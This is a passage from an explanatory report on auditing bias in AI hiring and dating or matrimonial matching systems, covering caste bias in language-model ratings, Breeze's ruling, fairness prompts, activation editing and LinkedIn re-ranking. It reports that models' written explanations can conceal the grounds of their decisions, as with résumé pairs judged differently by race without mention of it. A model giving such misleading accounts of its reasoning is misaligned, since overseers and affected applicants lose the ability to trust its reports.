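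Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the method with five models and 50 outcomes. They presented the same choices either plainly or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed across these five settings (the average rank correlation was 0.96), but for a typical pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of that range is probably noise, because it compares the highest of five estimates with the lowest.

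The exchange rates are therefore poor estimates of anything stable, although the direction of a preference may be more reliable. They are also weak evidence about hiring, because none of these studies tested whether a model that ranks nationalities this way ranks job applicants the same way. An employer worried by such results could run a paired test that varies applicants' nationalities.

### When a preference is a mistake

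A candidate's position in the prompt and a label such as "Candidate A" have no bearing on suitability, so preferences based on them are always errors. A preference for experience is harder to judge, because most employers would want experience to count but might dispute how much. An example brief from the Malt study says only that five years of experience "is preferred", yet having one year counted against a developer more than having distant skills, the worst daily rate and the wrong work location combined.

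Hoffmann and colleagues propose, but have not yet run, a comparison in which human recruiters rate the same profiles. The recruiters would later receive real recommendations based on their ratings, so they would have a reason to answer honestly. The comparison would reveal weights that no recruiter shares, but recruiters can be biased too, so their agreement wouldn't prove that a weight is right.

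The model's explanations can also reveal poor reasons for its preferences. The model marked down developers who charged less than the client offered, partly because a low rate "may indicate limited experience". But each profile already stated the developer's experience, so the model was partly counting experience twice. An auditor could check whether the penalty remains for developers with nine years' experience.

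The penalty for having no history on the site is a reasonable precaution for any one client. It is more troubling for the marketplace as a whole, because newcomers need a first project to build a history, and a model that ranks them low for every client makes that project harder to get.

Writing skill matters for a copywriter's job but is mostly irrelevant to a mechanic's. Even for a copywriter, a chatbot-written summary is poor evidence of skill. Favouring such summaries would also create a demographic gap if, for example, older applicants used chatbots less. An employer that finds a preference for AI-written text should therefore compare selection rates between groups.

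## Auditing matching for dating and marriage

Unlike an employer choosing among applicants, the users of a dating app choose each other, and they can choose only among the profiles that the app shows. A user's success therefore starts with two numbers:

likes received = times shown × share of viewers who like the profile

The number of likes a user gets depends on how often the app shows their profile and how often other users like it when they see it. If dark-skinned users get half as many likes as light-skinned users, the app may be showing them half as often, viewers may be liking them half as often, or both may contribute. An auditor can't separate these causes using only a log of likes, and also needs a log of which profiles each user saw.

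### Combining two people's preferences

A match needs both people to accept, so the app estimates each person's chance of liking the other and combines the two estimates into one ranking score.

Suppose Bob would like Alice with probability 0.2, and she would like him with probability 0.8. Three ways of combining the estimates give very different scores:

average = (0.8 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.5

harmonic mean = 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.32

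product = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16

The average lets Alice's enthusiasm make up for Bob's lack of it, so it ranks this pair above one in which both probabilities are 0.45. The other two rules reverse that order. The product is the chance of a match if the two decisions are independent. *Modeling and Solving Stable Matching under Probabilistic Preferences with Large Language Models* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also multiplies probabilities, to estimate how often two people would leave their assigned partners for each other. The harmonic mean is not a probability, but it penalises lopsided pairs more heavily than the product does. It puts a pair with 0.5 and 0.5 ahead of a pair with 0.9 and 0.3, while the product puts the lopsided pair slightly ahead.

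The choice of rule also affects how much of the users' prejudice reaches the ranking. Suppose Bob's probability would have been 0.4, but the app halves it because men like him often pass over women of Alice's ethnicity. The average falls by a sixth, from 0.6 to 0.5, and the harmonic mean falls by 40%. The product, which best predicts matches, falls by half, so it reflects the prejudice in full.

Predicting one person's likes more accurately may not help much with predicting matches. For *LoveBERT*, a master's thesis from the Dutch dating app Breeze, Jongerius (2022) trained a language model on the text of the app's profiles. The model predicted individual likes better than conventional methods, but it was no better at predicting which pairs would like each other.

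### How other people's swipes reduce exposure

A dating app can learn racial preferences without any data on race. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) reports that Breeze doesn't ask users for their ethnicity and that its algorithm has no access to their photographs. But users see the photographs, and the algorithm learns from their likes. If many users pass over dark-skinned people, their profiles get fewer likes, and the algorithm estimates that the next viewer probably won't like them either.

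That next viewer may have no such preference. Suppose Sam has just joined and would like light-skinned and dark-skinned people equally often. The app has no data on his taste, so it ranks profiles by everyone else's and sends him the top five, all light-skinned. He likes two of them. The app now has evidence that Sam likes light-skinned people and none about whether he likes anyone else. The dark-skinned users he would have liked never find out about him.

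A small difference matters more when the list is shorter, just as a strict cut-off widens a gap in hiring. On an app with endless swiping, Sam would eventually reach the profiles further down. Breeze sends only a handful of profiles a day, so its users can't get round the algorithm by rejecting everyone it suggests.

### Popular users and equal visibility

Carnegie Mellon University's *Popularity Matters More than Compatibility on Dating Apps* (2023) summarises the largest study of real platform data covered here, in which Celdir, Cho and Hwang examined more than 240,000 users of a large Asian dating platform over three months. The higher a user's average attractiveness score, the more likely the algorithm was to recommend that user. This popularity bias need not follow demographic lines, but if one ethnic group gets fewer likes on average, it will also reduce that group's exposure.

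The researchers then built a model of the platform's incentives to estimate the effect of giving popular and unpopular users equal chances of being recommended. In the model, revenue fell significantly because popular users prompt others to send more likes and messages. More surprisingly, the number of matches also fell, so equal visibility could leave users worse off overall.

For example, suppose 60% of viewers like Carla and she likes 20% of the people who like her. Showing her 100 times produces 12 matches. Only 20% of viewers like Dana, but she likes half of those who like her, so showing her 100 times produces 10. The app gets more matches by showing Carla. But if all the attention makes Carla choosier and she likes only 10% of the people who like her, she produces 6 matches, and the app gets more by showing Dana. In the researchers' result, too, popular users increase matches only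 as long as they don't become so selective that others can't match with them.

The loss of matches is an estimate from the model, since nobody ran a trial in which the platform equalised visibility. The comparison is also between popular and unpopular users, so it doesn't show how many matches would be lost by giving ethnic groups equal exposure. An app could equalise the groups' averages and still show the most popular people within each group more often. The model also predicts that a young platform will have little popularity bias, because many matches build its reputation, and that the bias will grow as the platform turns to maximising revenue. If so, an audit from an app's early years could soon be out of date.

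### Simulating a change before making it

Platforms seldom let outsiders experiment on their users, so some researchers experiment on simulated users. Ionescu, Hannák and Joseph (2021) wrote *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms* to try to settle a disagreement between two groups of scholars. Hutson and colleagues had argued that platforms could reduce same-race pairing by changing features such as search filters. Anderson and colleagues had concluded from their study of online dating that giving people of different races more opportunities to interact would not necessarily reduce same-race pairing.

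The simulation starts with 300 people and adds four on each of 2,000 turns, each representing about a day. Everyone belongs to one of two races and has other traits, some visible on a profile and others, such as a sense of humour, only in person. On each turn people can search, send messages, start or end a relationship, or give up on the site. Couples who stay together long enough go from messaging to meeting and then to a long-term relationship. People's preferences and stereotypes change with experience, and the social norms that influence them also change.

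The interventions reduced same-race pairing in long-term relationships by at most about 10%. How well they worked depended on what the researchers assumed about society, such as how strongly norms outside the platform favoured same-race couples. The effective interventions also tended to conflict with the platform's profits.

The platform's design made a small difference, which gives both sides some support. The 10% is not a forecast for any real app, because the researchers chose many of the simulation's rules and simplified race to two groups and attraction to heterosexual couples. A simulation like this is most useful for choosing which intervention to try first and which side effects to measure.

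### Testing live platforms from outside

Newer audits of live platforms are scarce, and several concern India, where matrimonial sites list caste and religion openly. Jain and Seth (2025) audited these sites' recommendation systems in *An Algorithmic Audit of Online Matrimonial Platforms in India*. An essay from CRFR, a research centre on families and relationships, argues that the sites largely direct users to partners of their own caste while letting them believe the choice is their own.

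A small test of the dating app Bumble shows how hard it is to prove anything about a matching system from outside the company. In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Bumble's Match Recommendations* (Kalra, Varghese and colleagues, 2023), five young people in India each set up two profiles that differed only in gender, with one listed as a man or woman and the other as non-binary. Bumble requires non-binary users to appear in searches for either men or women, so each pair of profiles should have received similar suggestions. Across 2,589 suggestions, the men's profiles were shown 9.1% more women than their non-binary counterparts, and the women's profiles were shown 6.8% more men.

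With only five participants, these gaps could easily be chance. Bumble also adjusts its suggestions based on swipes, so a participant who swiped a little differently on the second profile would have received different suggestions for that reason alone. An auditor can prevent this by having every test account follow a fixed swiping script.

A more basic problem is that Kalra and colleagues measured whom the app showed to the test profiles, not how often it showed the test profiles to others. A user whom the app rarely shows to others may see nothing unusual in their own suggestions. To measure exposure from outside, an auditor needs to use a second set of accounts to look for the test profiles and record where they appear. This is slow in a large city and takes up the time of real users who think the profiles are genuine. Kalra and colleagues avoided starting any interaction and planned to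 ask for consent if a match occurred.

### Can a language model tell who will like whom?

It makes sense to check whether an AI matchmaker can predict attraction before asking whether it is fair. Two recent tests used the same data, which Columbia Business School collected at speed-dating events from 2002 to 2004. Participants had four-minute dates, rated each other and said whom they wanted to meet again.

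In *Love First, Know Later*, Shang, Yan and Liu (2025) had language models simulate a date between two people, then had a model rate how well it went. Using only what was known before the real dates, the method would rank a couple who matched above one who did not about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that needs no simulated conversation, reached 61%. The simulation did slightly better on another measure of accuracy, 0.67 to 0.66. In a second test, on predicting divorce, logistic regression did clearly better.

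Kong and colleagues' result looks much better, with predictions of how much people liked their dates, on a scale from 1 to 10, off by only 1.03 points on average. But their model used the same people's ratings of how attractive, sincere, intelligent, fun and ambitious their dates were and how many interests they shared. A dating app doesn't have those ratings before a couple meets. Most scores were also near the middle, which made them easier to predict. In the same data, predicting 6 every time would have been off by 1.42 points.

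*How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models agree with people, and with each other, about who is likeable. The researchers wrote profiles of 12 imaginary students, expecting four to seem attractive as friends, four mixed and four unattractive. The attractive students were warm and considerate, while the unattractive ones were entitled, volatile or contemptuous. Thirty-four models rated each profile three times on a scale from 1 to 7. The three groups averaged 6.16, 4.70 and 2.93, and the models ranked the 12 students in nearly the same order, with an average correlation of 0.95. A group of 198 people rated six shorter profiles and ranked them in much the same order as the models did, but the models gave more extreme scores at both ends.

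This agreement shows that models can distinguish considerate people from unpleasant ones in a written description, but not that they can make matches. The researchers wrote the profiles to differ sharply, so most readers would rank them similarly. A matchmaker mostly has to choose among people who all seem reasonably nice and work out which of them a particular user would like. Averaging the human ratings removes differences in individual taste. In addition, the study asked about friendship and left out physical attraction.

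Agreement between models also has a drawback. If 34 models rank people in nearly the same order, then when one AI matchmaker rates someone poorly, its competitors probably will too, much as pymetrics could reject the same applicant for several employers. Agreement with human raters would not rule out bias either, since models can have the same biases as people.

Mahmud and colleagues tested for gender bias by switching the names and pronouns on six profiles, and the average rating from 14 models barely changed, from 4.22 to 4.21. A general preference for men or women in these ratings is therefore unlikely. But with six profiles, opposite effects for different kinds of people could have cancelled out, and the test didn't vary race, age or class.

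### Caste in language models' ratings

Caste is a hereditary ranking that still shapes most marriages in India. *Sima AIunty* (Naik, Kar and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed audit so far of language models as matchmakers, cites a 2012 survey in which only about 5% of marriages crossed caste lines.

Naik and colleagues started with 200 anonymised profiles of real men and women from Shaadi.com, a large matrimonial site. They made 25 versions of each, combining five castes with five income brackets that ran from 200,000–400,000 rupees a year to 5–7.5 million. The castes, from highest to lowest in the traditional order, were Brahmin, Kshatriya, Vaishya, Shudra and Dalit, whom others once called untouchable.

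Each model was prompted to take the point of view of a 25-year-old of a given caste who was "open to love but comes from a traditional family". It then rated a candidate from 1 to 10 for social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability. The table shows the average of the three ratings, first for a man's view of women and then for a woman's view of men. Two different castes are two steps apart on average, so the first column is roughly the second plus twice the third.

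| Model | Same caste minus other castes | Bonus for same caste | Loss per step of distance | Dalit candidates against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 2.2, 2.5 | 1.74, 1.98 | 0.24, 0.25 | −0.09, −0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.7, 3.0 | 1.38, 1.53 | 0.66, 0.75 | −0.51, −0.60 |
| Llama 4 | 1.6, 1.4 | 0.85, 0.81 | 0.38, 0.30 | −0.45, −0.39 |
| Qwen2 (1.5B) | 0.2, 0.2 | −0.06, −0.08 | 0.12, 0.15 | −0.33, −0.40 |
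| BharatGPT (3B) | 0.4, 0.5 | −0.30, 0.12 | 0.34, 0.21 | −0.33, −0.24 |

Naik and colleagues report that same-caste matches scored up to about 30% higher. They seem to mean three points on the ten-point scale, which is the gap in Gemini's scores when it rated men from a woman's point of view. GPT mostly distinguished people of the same caste from everyone else, while Gemini also lowered the score for each further step between castes. To check that these steps followed the traditional order, the researchers tested all 60 distinct ways of ordering the five castes. The traditional order fitted best or second best in 25 of 30 analyses. GPT and Gemini also preferred couples in which the man had the higher caste, as classical Hindu texts did.

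The two small models were different. Qwen rated Dalit candidates lower whatever the caste of the person seeking a match, but did not rate same-caste matches higher. BharatGPT, a model fine-tuned for Indian languages, mainly gave all candidates lower ratings when rating from a Dalit's point of view. Naik and colleagues suggest that such small models may lack the capacity to relate two people's castes to each other. If so, Qwen's small gap is not evidence that it is fair.

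Most of these results show an extra penalty for Dalits, but it is smaller than it looks because Dalits are at one end of the caste order and so are further from the other castes on average. The same is true of Brahmins, at the other end. When GPT answered from a man's view, Brahmin and Dalit women both averaged about 7.5 across the five castes of men, so distance explains all of the small Dalit deficit. From a woman's view, Dalit men averaged 5.6 and Brahmin men 5.9, a difference that distance can't explain.

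Income made little difference to the scores. When GPT scored matches from a woman's perspective, men in the lowest income bracket received 0.63 points less than men in the highest. From a Brahmin woman's perspective, a Brahmin man in the lowest bracket would therefore still score 2.4 points higher than an otherwise identical Dalit man in the highest. The paper says that higher income slightly reduced the penalty for caste distance, but its figures show a slightly smaller penalty for poorer men.

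It's harder to tell whether the models are biased or just answering the question. They were asked to rate how a traditional family would receive the match, and in much of India a low rating for a match between castes would be accurate. GPT's ratings partly fit this explanation, since caste distance lowered its ratings for social acceptance about twice as much as its ratings for marital stability, while low income mattered more for stability. The same problem came up with salaries, where a model may predict lower pay for women without recommending that employers pay them less.

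Naik and colleagues told Llama and BharatGPT to ignore caste and refuse biased viewpoints. Llama's gap shrank by about a third, and BharatGPT's shrank only in the woman's view. But the original prompt still asked for the traditional point of view, so the models had contradictory instructions. The researchers acknowledge that the test can't separate the models' own bias from the bias the prompt requested. A better test would remove the evaluator's caste and family from the prompt and ask which couple would be happier. A gap that remained would be much stronger evidence of bias.

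An app that used the original prompt to rank people would disadvantage Dalits in either case. Even a correct prediction that families will object is a poor reason to hide someone from a user who might not care what the families think.

### AI matchmakers in 2026

AI matchmaking is now a commercial product. Marketplace's *Can AI help people find love?* (2026), a radio programme from 3 December, describes an AI "shakeup" of the dating industry. The South China Morning Post reports that Known, the app that interviews users by voice and proposes one person at a time, has held a party where guests opened envelopes to learn whom the AI had picked for them. The Walrus's *Can a Machine Find You a Soulmate?* reports that matrimonial companies in India use AI to predict what partners their customers will want.

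Companies publish some information about how their systems work. Breeze says it uses machine learning to produce as many dates as possible. The system first removes people outside a user's limits on things like age, area, gender and language, and each user can add one "dealbreaker". An outsider can learn from this what the system is designed to maximise, but not how often it shows members of each ethnic group.

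An app like Known is even harder to audit than a swiping app. Each test account needs a 15-minute conversation, in which the tester's voice may reveal their age, sex, accent and class. Weeks later, the account produces one result. Suppose an auditor pairs accounts with different accents to test whether they are equally likely to get a proposal within a month, and the results differ in 30% of pairs. Detecting a gap of ten percentage points would take about 235 pairs, or 470 conversations.

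Known gives a written explanation of each match, and frequent mentions of religion or family background would be worth investigating. But the app may have used those things even if the explanations never mention them, because a language model can write a plausible explanation for a choice it made on other grounds. If the company names the model it uses, outsiders can test that model directly. They would still have to guess the prompt, and the caste audit shows how much the prompt can matter.

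### Whose preferences may an app follow?

Hardly anyone defends an employer who rejects applicants because of their race, but most people think that adults may choose a partner for any reason or none. Many would say that a dating app is doing its job when it learns what its users want and provides it. This also spares people from being shown to those who would reject them. Minority users can have good reasons to look for someone from the same group, which Ionescu and colleagues accept even though they study ways to reduce same-race pairing.

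Those who want platforms to intervene reply that an app chooses whom people see, and that its suggestions can make a prejudice seem normal or even objective. Ionescu and colleagues note that same-race pairing also contributes to segregation and to income gaps between racial groups. Naik and colleagues worry that families could cite an AI's low rating as neutral proof that a marriage between castes would fail. They propose that platforms treat caste as a protected attribute and keep it out of rankings, but admit that some users may find the results unrealistic.

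Both arguments are stronger against some practices than others. A Dalit woman who fears violence from a higher-caste family has an excellent reason to restrict her own search, and a system that ignored caste entirely would remove that protection. The appeal to intimate choice is much weaker when the app applies other people's preferences to Sam, who never expressed any, instead of finding out what he likes. An explicit filter at least reflects the choice of the person who sets it, although it too can make a whole group invisible if enough people use it.

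Breeze is the best test case because the company raised the problem itself. Some users had complained of seeing too little ethnic diversity, and Breeze's own check suggested that it showed dark-skinned people less often. Thomas Crul, a researcher at Breeze, wrote that the company suspected its algorithm "reinforces human prejudices" (quoted in Global Dating Insights' *Breeze Looks to Fix its Discriminatory AI*). In 2023 Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it was allowed to correct the suspected bias.

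The Institute answered that Breeze had to correct the algorithm. Users are free to prefer partners of a certain ethnicity, but a company providing a service may not amplify those preferences. The Institute classed the discrimination as indirect because the algorithm had no data on ethnicity. Breeze had not tried to justify it. The Institute also held that a correction would not be positive discrimination, because it would give dark-skinned users a more equal position, not a privileged one.

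The ruling is limited evidence about the facts because the Institute accepted Breeze's account of its algorithm without a statistical test. The ruling is also only advisory, and the Institute did not decide whether the discrimination was illegal. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think Breeze might have been able to justify its algorithm by showing that it served a legitimate aim and that no less harmful method would have worked.

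They also point out that the ruling doesn't address whether an app may reproduce its users' preferences without amplifying them. An app can amplify preferences while seeming only to reproduce them. Suppose viewers like 30% of the light-skinned people they see and 24% of the dark-skinned people. If the app shows everyone equally often, dark-skinned users get 80 likes for every 100 that light-skinned users get. If it shows people in proportion to how often viewers like them, dark-skinned users appear 80% as often as light-skinned users, and viewers like them 80% as often when they appear. They then get only 64 likes for every 100, because the app has counted the same preference twice. Only equal exposure would reproduce the users' preferences without amplifying them.

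Equal exposure has problems as a legal standard. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine one group whose members leave the app after a single successful date and another whose members like to keep looking. The app will show the first group less, and nobody is worse off. An auditor could allow for this by comparing people who are equally active, but people whom the app seldom shows may become less active as a result, in which case the comparison would hide the discrimination it was meant to measure. Exposure in proportion to popularity fits dating worst, since it implies that some ethnic groups deserve more attention than others.

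Breeze also can't easily measure any of this, because EU data-protection law generally forbids it to record users' ethnicity. It could ask for consent, but the people who agreed might not be typical. A paired test with volunteers wouldn't require ethnicity data on other users. The auditor would create two new profiles with identical text, one with photographs of a light-skinned person and the other with photographs of a dark-skinned person. Because the algorithm doesn't use photographs, both profiles should start with the same exposure. If the app later shows the dark-skinned person less, the difference must have come from viewers' responses, and the auditor can compare it with how often viewers liked each profile when they saw it.

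## Reducing bias and checking that the remedy works

Breeze had to correct its algorithm, but a correction can fail or cause new problems, so it needs as much testing as the original system. A company can remove identity cues from the model's input, instruct the model to be fair, edit the model, re-order its results or have people review them. It should test the remedy on applications that were not used to design it. It should also check that the system still identifies good candidates, because a system that picked people at random would show no gap between groups but would be useless.

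### Removing names and other identity cues

In 2021, LinkedIn added an option to its recruiting product that lets recruiters hide candidates' names and photographs, according to *New LinkedIn Feature Aims to Help Recruiters Reduce Bias When Sourcing* (Maurer, 2021). Hiding the name removes a gap that the name alone causes.

The name is often only part of the cause. In the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues, removing the name, title and pronouns would leave about two fifths of DeepSeek's gap when it plays an ordinary recruiter, and would change almost nothing for GPT-4o-mini.

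A candidate's college can also reveal their race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added a line to anonymised résumés saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). Models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges, despite an instruction in the prompt not to discriminate. The colleges may also differ in prestige. But suppressing the models' representation of race shrank the gap, which suggests that race was at least part of the reason.

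An employer could delete colleges, languages and clubs as well, but some of these are qualifications. It also needs to keep names and any demographic answers in a separate file, or it can't measure outcomes by group later.

A name-swap test can't show whether anonymisation has failed, because the two applications are identical once the names are removed and any difference in their results is random. The auditor should test the cues that remain, as Tan and colleagues did, and compare real selection rates before and after anonymisation. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns, the impact ratios barely changed.

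### Telling the model to be fair

Adding a sentence to the prompt takes almost no effort, and in 2023 both Tamkin and colleagues and Veldanda and colleagues found that it worked well in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks tested four instructions in more realistic conditions: a short reminder that discrimination is illegal, Tamkin and colleagues' strongly worded warning against favouring or penalising any group, a request to check for hidden assumptions, and a long statement about fair hiring. The models then decided whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical except for cues to race and sex.

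In the simple version, the gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, copied from its careers page. With Meta's details, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o all favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. For Mistral Small, an open-weight model, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Across the study, gaps reached 12 points, and 15 for individual combinations of model, setting and instruction. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

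The racial gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In the top-10% test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone.

The diversity language on Meta's careers page does not seem to explain the gaps, which were about as large after the researchers deleted it. Stricter selection explains some of the increase. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple setting and only 40% in the realistic one, so many more candidates were near the cut-off. If its scores followed a bell curve, the preference that produced a 2-point gap at 87% acceptance would produce a gap of less than 4 points at 40%. Most of the rise to 11 points must therefore have another cause.

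The main results don't include the same realistic prompts without a fairness instruction, so the instructions may have reduced an even larger gap. The models are also from 2024 and 2025, and *Minimal But Conditional* found very small effects when it used "culture fit" language with newer models. The 12-point gaps are better evidence that a fairness prompt can fail than that current models have gaps that large.

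Reading the model's explanations would not reveal the failure. The researchers examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic cues, and its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. In one pair, the model accepted Tamika Williams because her skills from military work were transferable. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly because he lacked experience at a modern technology company.

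To find out whether an instruction works, an employer has to run the paired test on its full prompt, with and without the instruction, at its actual acceptance rate. It should repeat the test after any change to the prompt, including a new company description.

### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks tried to make the model unable to use race and sex, rather than asking it to ignore them. Each layer of a language model represents every word or part of a word in a text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Like an embedding, an activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Some directions in this space correspond to concepts, and the researchers looked for those for race and sex.

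To find the direction for race, the researchers ran the model on invented texts about Black and White people and averaged the activations for each group. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number in the result by its usual spread so that a few highly variable numbers would not dominate, and scaled the result to a length of 1. They found the direction for gender the same way, using texts about men and women.

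Suppose the texts about White people average 3 along the race direction and those about Black people average 1. The midpoint is 2. While the model reads a résumé, the edit moves every activation to that midpoint:

new activation = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction, v·u is how far the activation extends along u, and b is the midpoint. If b is 2, an activation that extends 2.8 along u moves down by 0.8 and one that extends 1.3 moves up by 0.7, so both end at 2. The parts of the activation at right angles to u stay the same. The edit applies to every word in every layer, for race and sex together.

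The researchers call this affine concept editing. They had also tried setting the value to zero, but this damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they no longer gave valid answers. Zero can be far from the values that normally occur in a model, while the midpoint is between two of them.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all of them. The researchers derived the directions from short invented texts, but the edit also worked on real résumés, with different companies' descriptions and with colleges as the only cue. An earlier edit by Nguyen and Tan roughly halved racial bias in two small models but worked poorly when the prompt's format changed.

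The table shows two side effects. The exam is MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the acceptance rates are from the realistic setting.

| Model | Exam score before | Exam score after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
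| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting bias, but that can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. If two groups of equal size are 11 points apart and the edit brings both to a rate between the two, the average moves by at most 5.5 points. Closing a gap of the same size between men and women could add another 5.5, for a total of 11. The edit must also have made the model more lenient, so an employer would have to reset its cut-off.

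The exam doesn't measure how well a model judges résumés, so an employer should check that the edited model still gives lower scores to applicants who lack required qualifications. Roy and colleagues ran this check on unedited models. The employer should also repeat the paired test with cues that weren't used to build the edit. The edit covers only Black and White candidates and men and women, so other groups need their own tests.

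Only someone who can run the model on their own computers can make this edit, so an employer that uses a commercial model through the internet depends on the developer to make it. The gaps in this study favoured Black and female candidates, so closing them removes an advantage for those groups. This meets the standard of equal treatment, but it could lower the impact ratio if those groups were already advancing at lower rates.

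### Re-ranking towards a target share

Re-ranking changes the order of the list without changing the model's scores. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes the rule that LinkedIn adopted. If a group's target share is p, its minimum number of people in the top k places should be p × k rounded down, and its maximum should be p × k rounded up. The software fills the list from the top. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, its highest-scoring remaining candidate gets the next place. Otherwise, the place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that has not reached its maximum.

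This example uses the ten applicants from earlier, five from group A and five from group B, with invented scores. Each group's target share is half.

| Place | Original order | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, 95 | A, 95 |
| 2 | A, 93 | B, 88 |
| 3 | A, 90 | A, 93 |
| 4 | B, 88 | B, 84 |
| 5 | A, 86 | A, 90 |
| 6 | B, 84 | B, 81 |
| 7 | B, 81 | A, 86 |
| 8 | A, 79 | B, 75 |
| 9 | B, 75 | A, 79 |
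| 10 | B, 72 | B, 72 |

Neither group has a minimum for first place, so it goes to the candidate with the highest score. Each group must have one person by second place, so the highest-scoring B candidate moves up. The shortlist of four now has two people from each group, which raises the impact ratio from 0.33 to 1 and lowers the average score only from 91.5 to 90. The ratio of the groups' exposure improves from 0.60 to 0.80 but doesn't reach 1, because an A candidate still comes first in every pair.

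The choice of target matters more than the algorithm. LinkedIn's target was the share of each sex among the people who matched the recruiter's search. Recruiter's *LinkedIn launches new tools and upgrades products* (2018) gives the example of a pool of 6,500 engineers, 40% of them women, where women would make up 40% of each page of results. If the search excludes qualified women, for example because they describe the same skills in other words, the target will be too low and re-ranking will preserve the error.

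### LinkedIn's deployment

LinkedIn tested the rule for three weeks in 2018 by showing re-ranked results to a randomly chosen half of several hundred thousand recruiters. The share of searches that met the rule's minimum for both sexes rose from 33% to 95%. In the top 100 places, the less well represented sex went from about 77% of its target share to 99%. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates answered positively did not change significantly. LinkedIn then extended the rule to all its recruiters worldwide.

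The first two results mainly confirm that the software worked as intended. Geyik and colleagues report total messages, not messages to women, so the experiment doesn't show whether re-ranking got more women contacted or hired. It does show that the change didn't noticeably inconvenience recruiters, which had been a serious commercial worry.

LinkedIn made re-ranking the last step because at that point it works with any model, and because other rules, such as hiding people who already work for the recruiter's company, also change the list after scoring. MIT Technology Review (2021) still described it as a separate algorithm that corrects skewed recommendations. In 2022, LinkedIn introduced "Diversity Nudges", which prompt recruiters to broaden a search that returns few people from one group (Fortune, 2022).

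LinkedIn took a more cautious position in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023), which separates "equal AI treatment" from "product equity". Equal AI treatment means that people with the same score should be equally likely to turn out qualified, whatever their group. Nudges and re-ranking fall under product equity, as additional measures. The paper describes re-ranking as one possible strategy but does not state whether LinkedIn still used it.

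An outside audit suggests that it probably did in 2025. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) used a cheaper version of the recruiting product, which anyone with a plausible profile can get for $170 a month. The researchers collected data on about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches and inferred sex from first names. They never saw a diversity nudge. Women were under-represented in the first 25 places of nearly every search for which the researchers could estimate women's share of the whole pool. By about 75th place, the gap had almost disappeared.

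The rule allows some shortfall at the very top. If women are 20% of the pool, it requires no women in the first four places, but at least five in the first page of 25. Rounding can leave a group short by less than one person, so a larger shortfall would mean that the rule isn't running or that LinkedIn and the auditors classify some people differently.

Behzad and colleagues compared their results with LinkedIn's published average of 99% of the target. That comparison is too strict for a single page: if the ideal is 7.5 women, a page with seven reaches only 93% of the target. They therefore also ran an analysis that allowed for rounding, and still found women under-represented at the top of the results. This analysis used only 12 searches, chosen because nearly all their results were visible, so it is good evidence of a problem in those searches but weak evidence about LinkedIn as a whole.

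They also repeated searches over five days. Women in the top 25 or 50 were about seven percentage points more likely than men to drop out of that group. A recruiter who returns to a search later in the week is less likely to find the same women than the same men, and an audit of a single day's list would not detect this.

### Do targets treat individuals unfairly?

In the re-ranked list, an A candidate with 90 points loses a place on the shortlist to a B candidate with 84 only because of their groups. That is unfair by the standard of equal treatment. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues concede that if a search returns 80 men and 20 women, raising the women's share above 20% means treating candidates differently because of their gender. Showing 20% women on every page doesn't change the overall share, but it still uses gender to decide who appears first.

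Defenders of targets reply that a score is only an estimate and a difference of six points may reflect bias in the data or requirements that are too narrow. In the original example, all ten people were equally qualified, and the top three ranked highest because the system rewarded rowing. In that case, moving B candidates up takes away an advantage that the A candidates had not earned. Defenders can add that a recruiter still chooses whom to contact, so re-ranking affects only which candidates the recruiter sees.

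The reply is strong when there is good reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't make re-ranking the best remedy. The credit for rowing had already disadvantaged the two A candidates who didn't row, and re-ranking moves them down further, from fifth and eighth place to seventh and ninth. Removing that credit would treat all ten candidates fairly. Re-ranking makes more sense when the company has evidence of a bias but can't find its source. Geyik and colleagues themselves describe it as a "fail-safe" that complements work on the data and the model. Whether the law allows group targets depends on the country and the purpose.

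### Human review

Companies often present human review as the safeguard for whatever the earlier steps miss. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. They tested whether reviewers correct a biased system.

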